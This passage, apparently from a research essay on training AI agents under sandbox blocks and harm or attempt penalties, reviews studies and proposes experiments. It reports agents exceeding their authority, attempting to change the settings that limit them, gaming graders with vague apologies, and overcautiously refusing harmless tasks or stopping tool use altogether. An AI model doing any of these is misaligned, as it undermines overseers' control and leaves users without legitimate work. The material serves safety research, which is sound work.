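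The grader also needs a standard for reports, or the agent can earn the credit with a vague apology. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) asks agents to explain what makes the task hard, what they tried and why it failed, and what a human should look into. In a sandbox, the grader can check the agent's account of what it tried and why it failed against the log.

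### Varying what the sandbox does

An agent that always gets an error message after a harmful call can learn to be careful only after seeing the error. To prevent this, the sandbox could block a harmful deletion in some runs and carry it out in a disposable copy in others. If the only penalty is for actual harm, this works like a block that sometimes fails, with the grader penalizing the deletions that get through.

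If that penalty is 1 and the sandbox blocks half of the harmful deletions, trying first beats the safe route when *p* is below 0.18. If the sandbox blocks nine out of ten, the threshold rises to 0.48, and lowering it to 0.10 would take a harm penalty of 8.92, which the agent would rarely receive.

The earlier penalties of 0.88 for a blocked attempt and 1 for harm are simpler to use and give both runs the same score. The threshold is then 0.10 however often the sandbox blocks, and the agent gains nothing by predicting the sandbox's response. Equal scores also keep chance differences in that response from affecting the update.

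With equal scores, varying the response doesn't change the incentive to try first, but it could still help. The agent would get practice in situations where no error arrives, and the designer could estimate the false-alarm rate by checking which flagged deletions were harmless when they ran. Both benefits are inferences from the example, not results from a trained language model.

Some training does vary the replies for other purposes, as Sha and colleagues did with random answers from their simulated user. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), tools with limited permissions sometimes return temporary errors unrelated to permission. The agent is meant to learn to try again or use another limited tool instead of a more powerful one. Tu and Tu used similar tasks when they trained their model further on 400 tasks, half of them new. Their original training had made no difference to how often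 the model used too much authority on the benchmark from *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, but after the further training the share of such cases fell from 45% to 38%.

Running deletions in disposable copies takes computing and storage, and a copy can omit something that matters. A designer can use less of both by making a copy only when the detector flags a call. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used saved sandbox states to predict how much harm an agent would do if a new gate refused its risky calls and let it try again. Their log of 7,200 runs without the gate contained no refusals, so they couldn't learn from it what the agent would do after one. They restored the sandbox to each point where the gate would have refused a call and reran the agent only from there. Their predictions were within 0.015 of the harm measured in live tests and took half as many agent calls as a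 live test.

The predictions failed when the agent knew about the gate in advance, and when agents that normally shared a workspace started from clean copies of it. A training copy therefore has to include any changes other agents made.

### A test that would separate the schemes

These experiments leave open how a language model trained with a block would behave without it. Yu compared training signals in a language model but collected most of the training runs without a block. Yang and colleagues removed a filter after training but used a simulated robot. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) trained language models with a safety instruction in their context and tested them without it. GRPO reached the highest training reward of three methods but brought no improvement once the instruction was removed. However, the instruction was text that the model could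 read, and it didn't block any calls.

A direct test would train copies of the same checkpoint, each under a different scheme, with the same tasks and number of updates. The tasks should include folders whose descriptions indicate a risk of about 0.3, where a harm penalty behind a block favors trying first and the other schemes in the table below favor checking. The algorithm should leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would make these predictions less distinct. Each scheme needs several training runs, because Tu and Tu's runs differed by 12 percentage points under the same reward.

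After training, the designer would freeze the models and take five measurements. The entries are predictions based on the arithmetic and the earlier experiments, and nobody has tested them together.

| Training | Attempts with the block | Harm without the block | Repeats after a refusal | Refusals of harmless tasks | Harms the detector never covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, harm penalty | Many | Much | Many | Few | No improvement |
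| Block, attempt penalty | Few | Little | Few | Most | No improvement, perhaps worse |
| Block or copy at random, both penalties, cap and credit | Few | Little | Few | Some | Some improvement |
| Disposable copy, harm penalty | Few | Little | Unknown | Few | Improvement if the grader sees the damage |

While the block is on, the log has to count attempts separately from harm, as Hossain and Mahmud (2026) show in *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits*. Their agents could change their own settings, but a check refused changes to the settings that limited them. The agents attempted such changes in 65 of 167 cases and saved none. In an earlier evaluation of the same software, six hostile web pages also did no harm, but the agent never attempted anything harmful, so the result gave no evidence that the safeguard worked.

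**Harm without the block.** The designer would repeat the tasks in a disposable copy of the environment that blocks no actions. Before that, a script should carry out each harmful action to confirm that it can succeed. Hossain and Mahmud ran this check on every protected setting so that they wouldn't credit an agent with restraint when the change was impossible.

Measuring attempts with the block on can't replace testing without it. In Yu's experiment, the trained agent made forbidden calls at similar rates with the block on (8.8% of runs) and off (9.2%). But in one set of tasks in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases with a block and completed one in only 41% without it.

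The measure of repeats after a refusal should be the number of blocked calls for each distinct action, averaged by task. It should exclude calls the agent sends again after meeting the missing requirement. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, five of 88 tasks accounted for half of all blocked actions, so a simple total would give those five as much weight as the other 83 combined.

**Refusals of harmless tasks.** Each harmful task needs a matching task in which the same action is allowed, because an agent can avoid harm by no longer using a tool at all. On travel tasks, Yu's agent stopped creating calendar events, even when a task required one, and its success rate fell from 33% to 17%. In a separate airline experiment, a trained agent broke no rules about changing bookings because it made no changes in any of its 60 runs.

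A detector can have the same fault. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) compares cases that differ only in whether the user has authorized an action. Adding a second guard to one model prevented only one wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests. Using that guard to assign attempt penalties would mostly train the agent to refuse legitimate work.

The wording of the tasks can hide the behavior being tested. Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code exceeded its authority in 17.1% of runs, but in none when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do. The test should leave out such statements and include situations known to provoke mistakes. For example, OpenAI found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the run.

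Before training, the designer would choose some kinds of damage and remove them from the detector. It might recognize deletion commands, for instance, but not a command that empties a file by overwriting it. An attempt penalty would then not discourage overwriting and might even encourage it, while a penalty for harm done in a disposable copy could still apply.

The wording of the requests should change too. Hossain and Mahmud found that a prompt forbidding changes to six named settings stopped every request that used those names. When users described only what they wanted, the agent still changed a protected setting in 10 of 36 cases, compared with 8 of 36 without the prohibition. Training might produce a similarly narrow habit.

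Yu's results suggest that some caution carries over to new areas, but unevenly. An agent trained only on banking and travel made forbidden calls in 16.7% of runs on office tasks, down from 34.8%. Most of the drop came from email and calendar tools that also appeared in the travel tasks. Forbidden file deletions, which did not appear in training, rose from 3.9% of runs to 8.3%.
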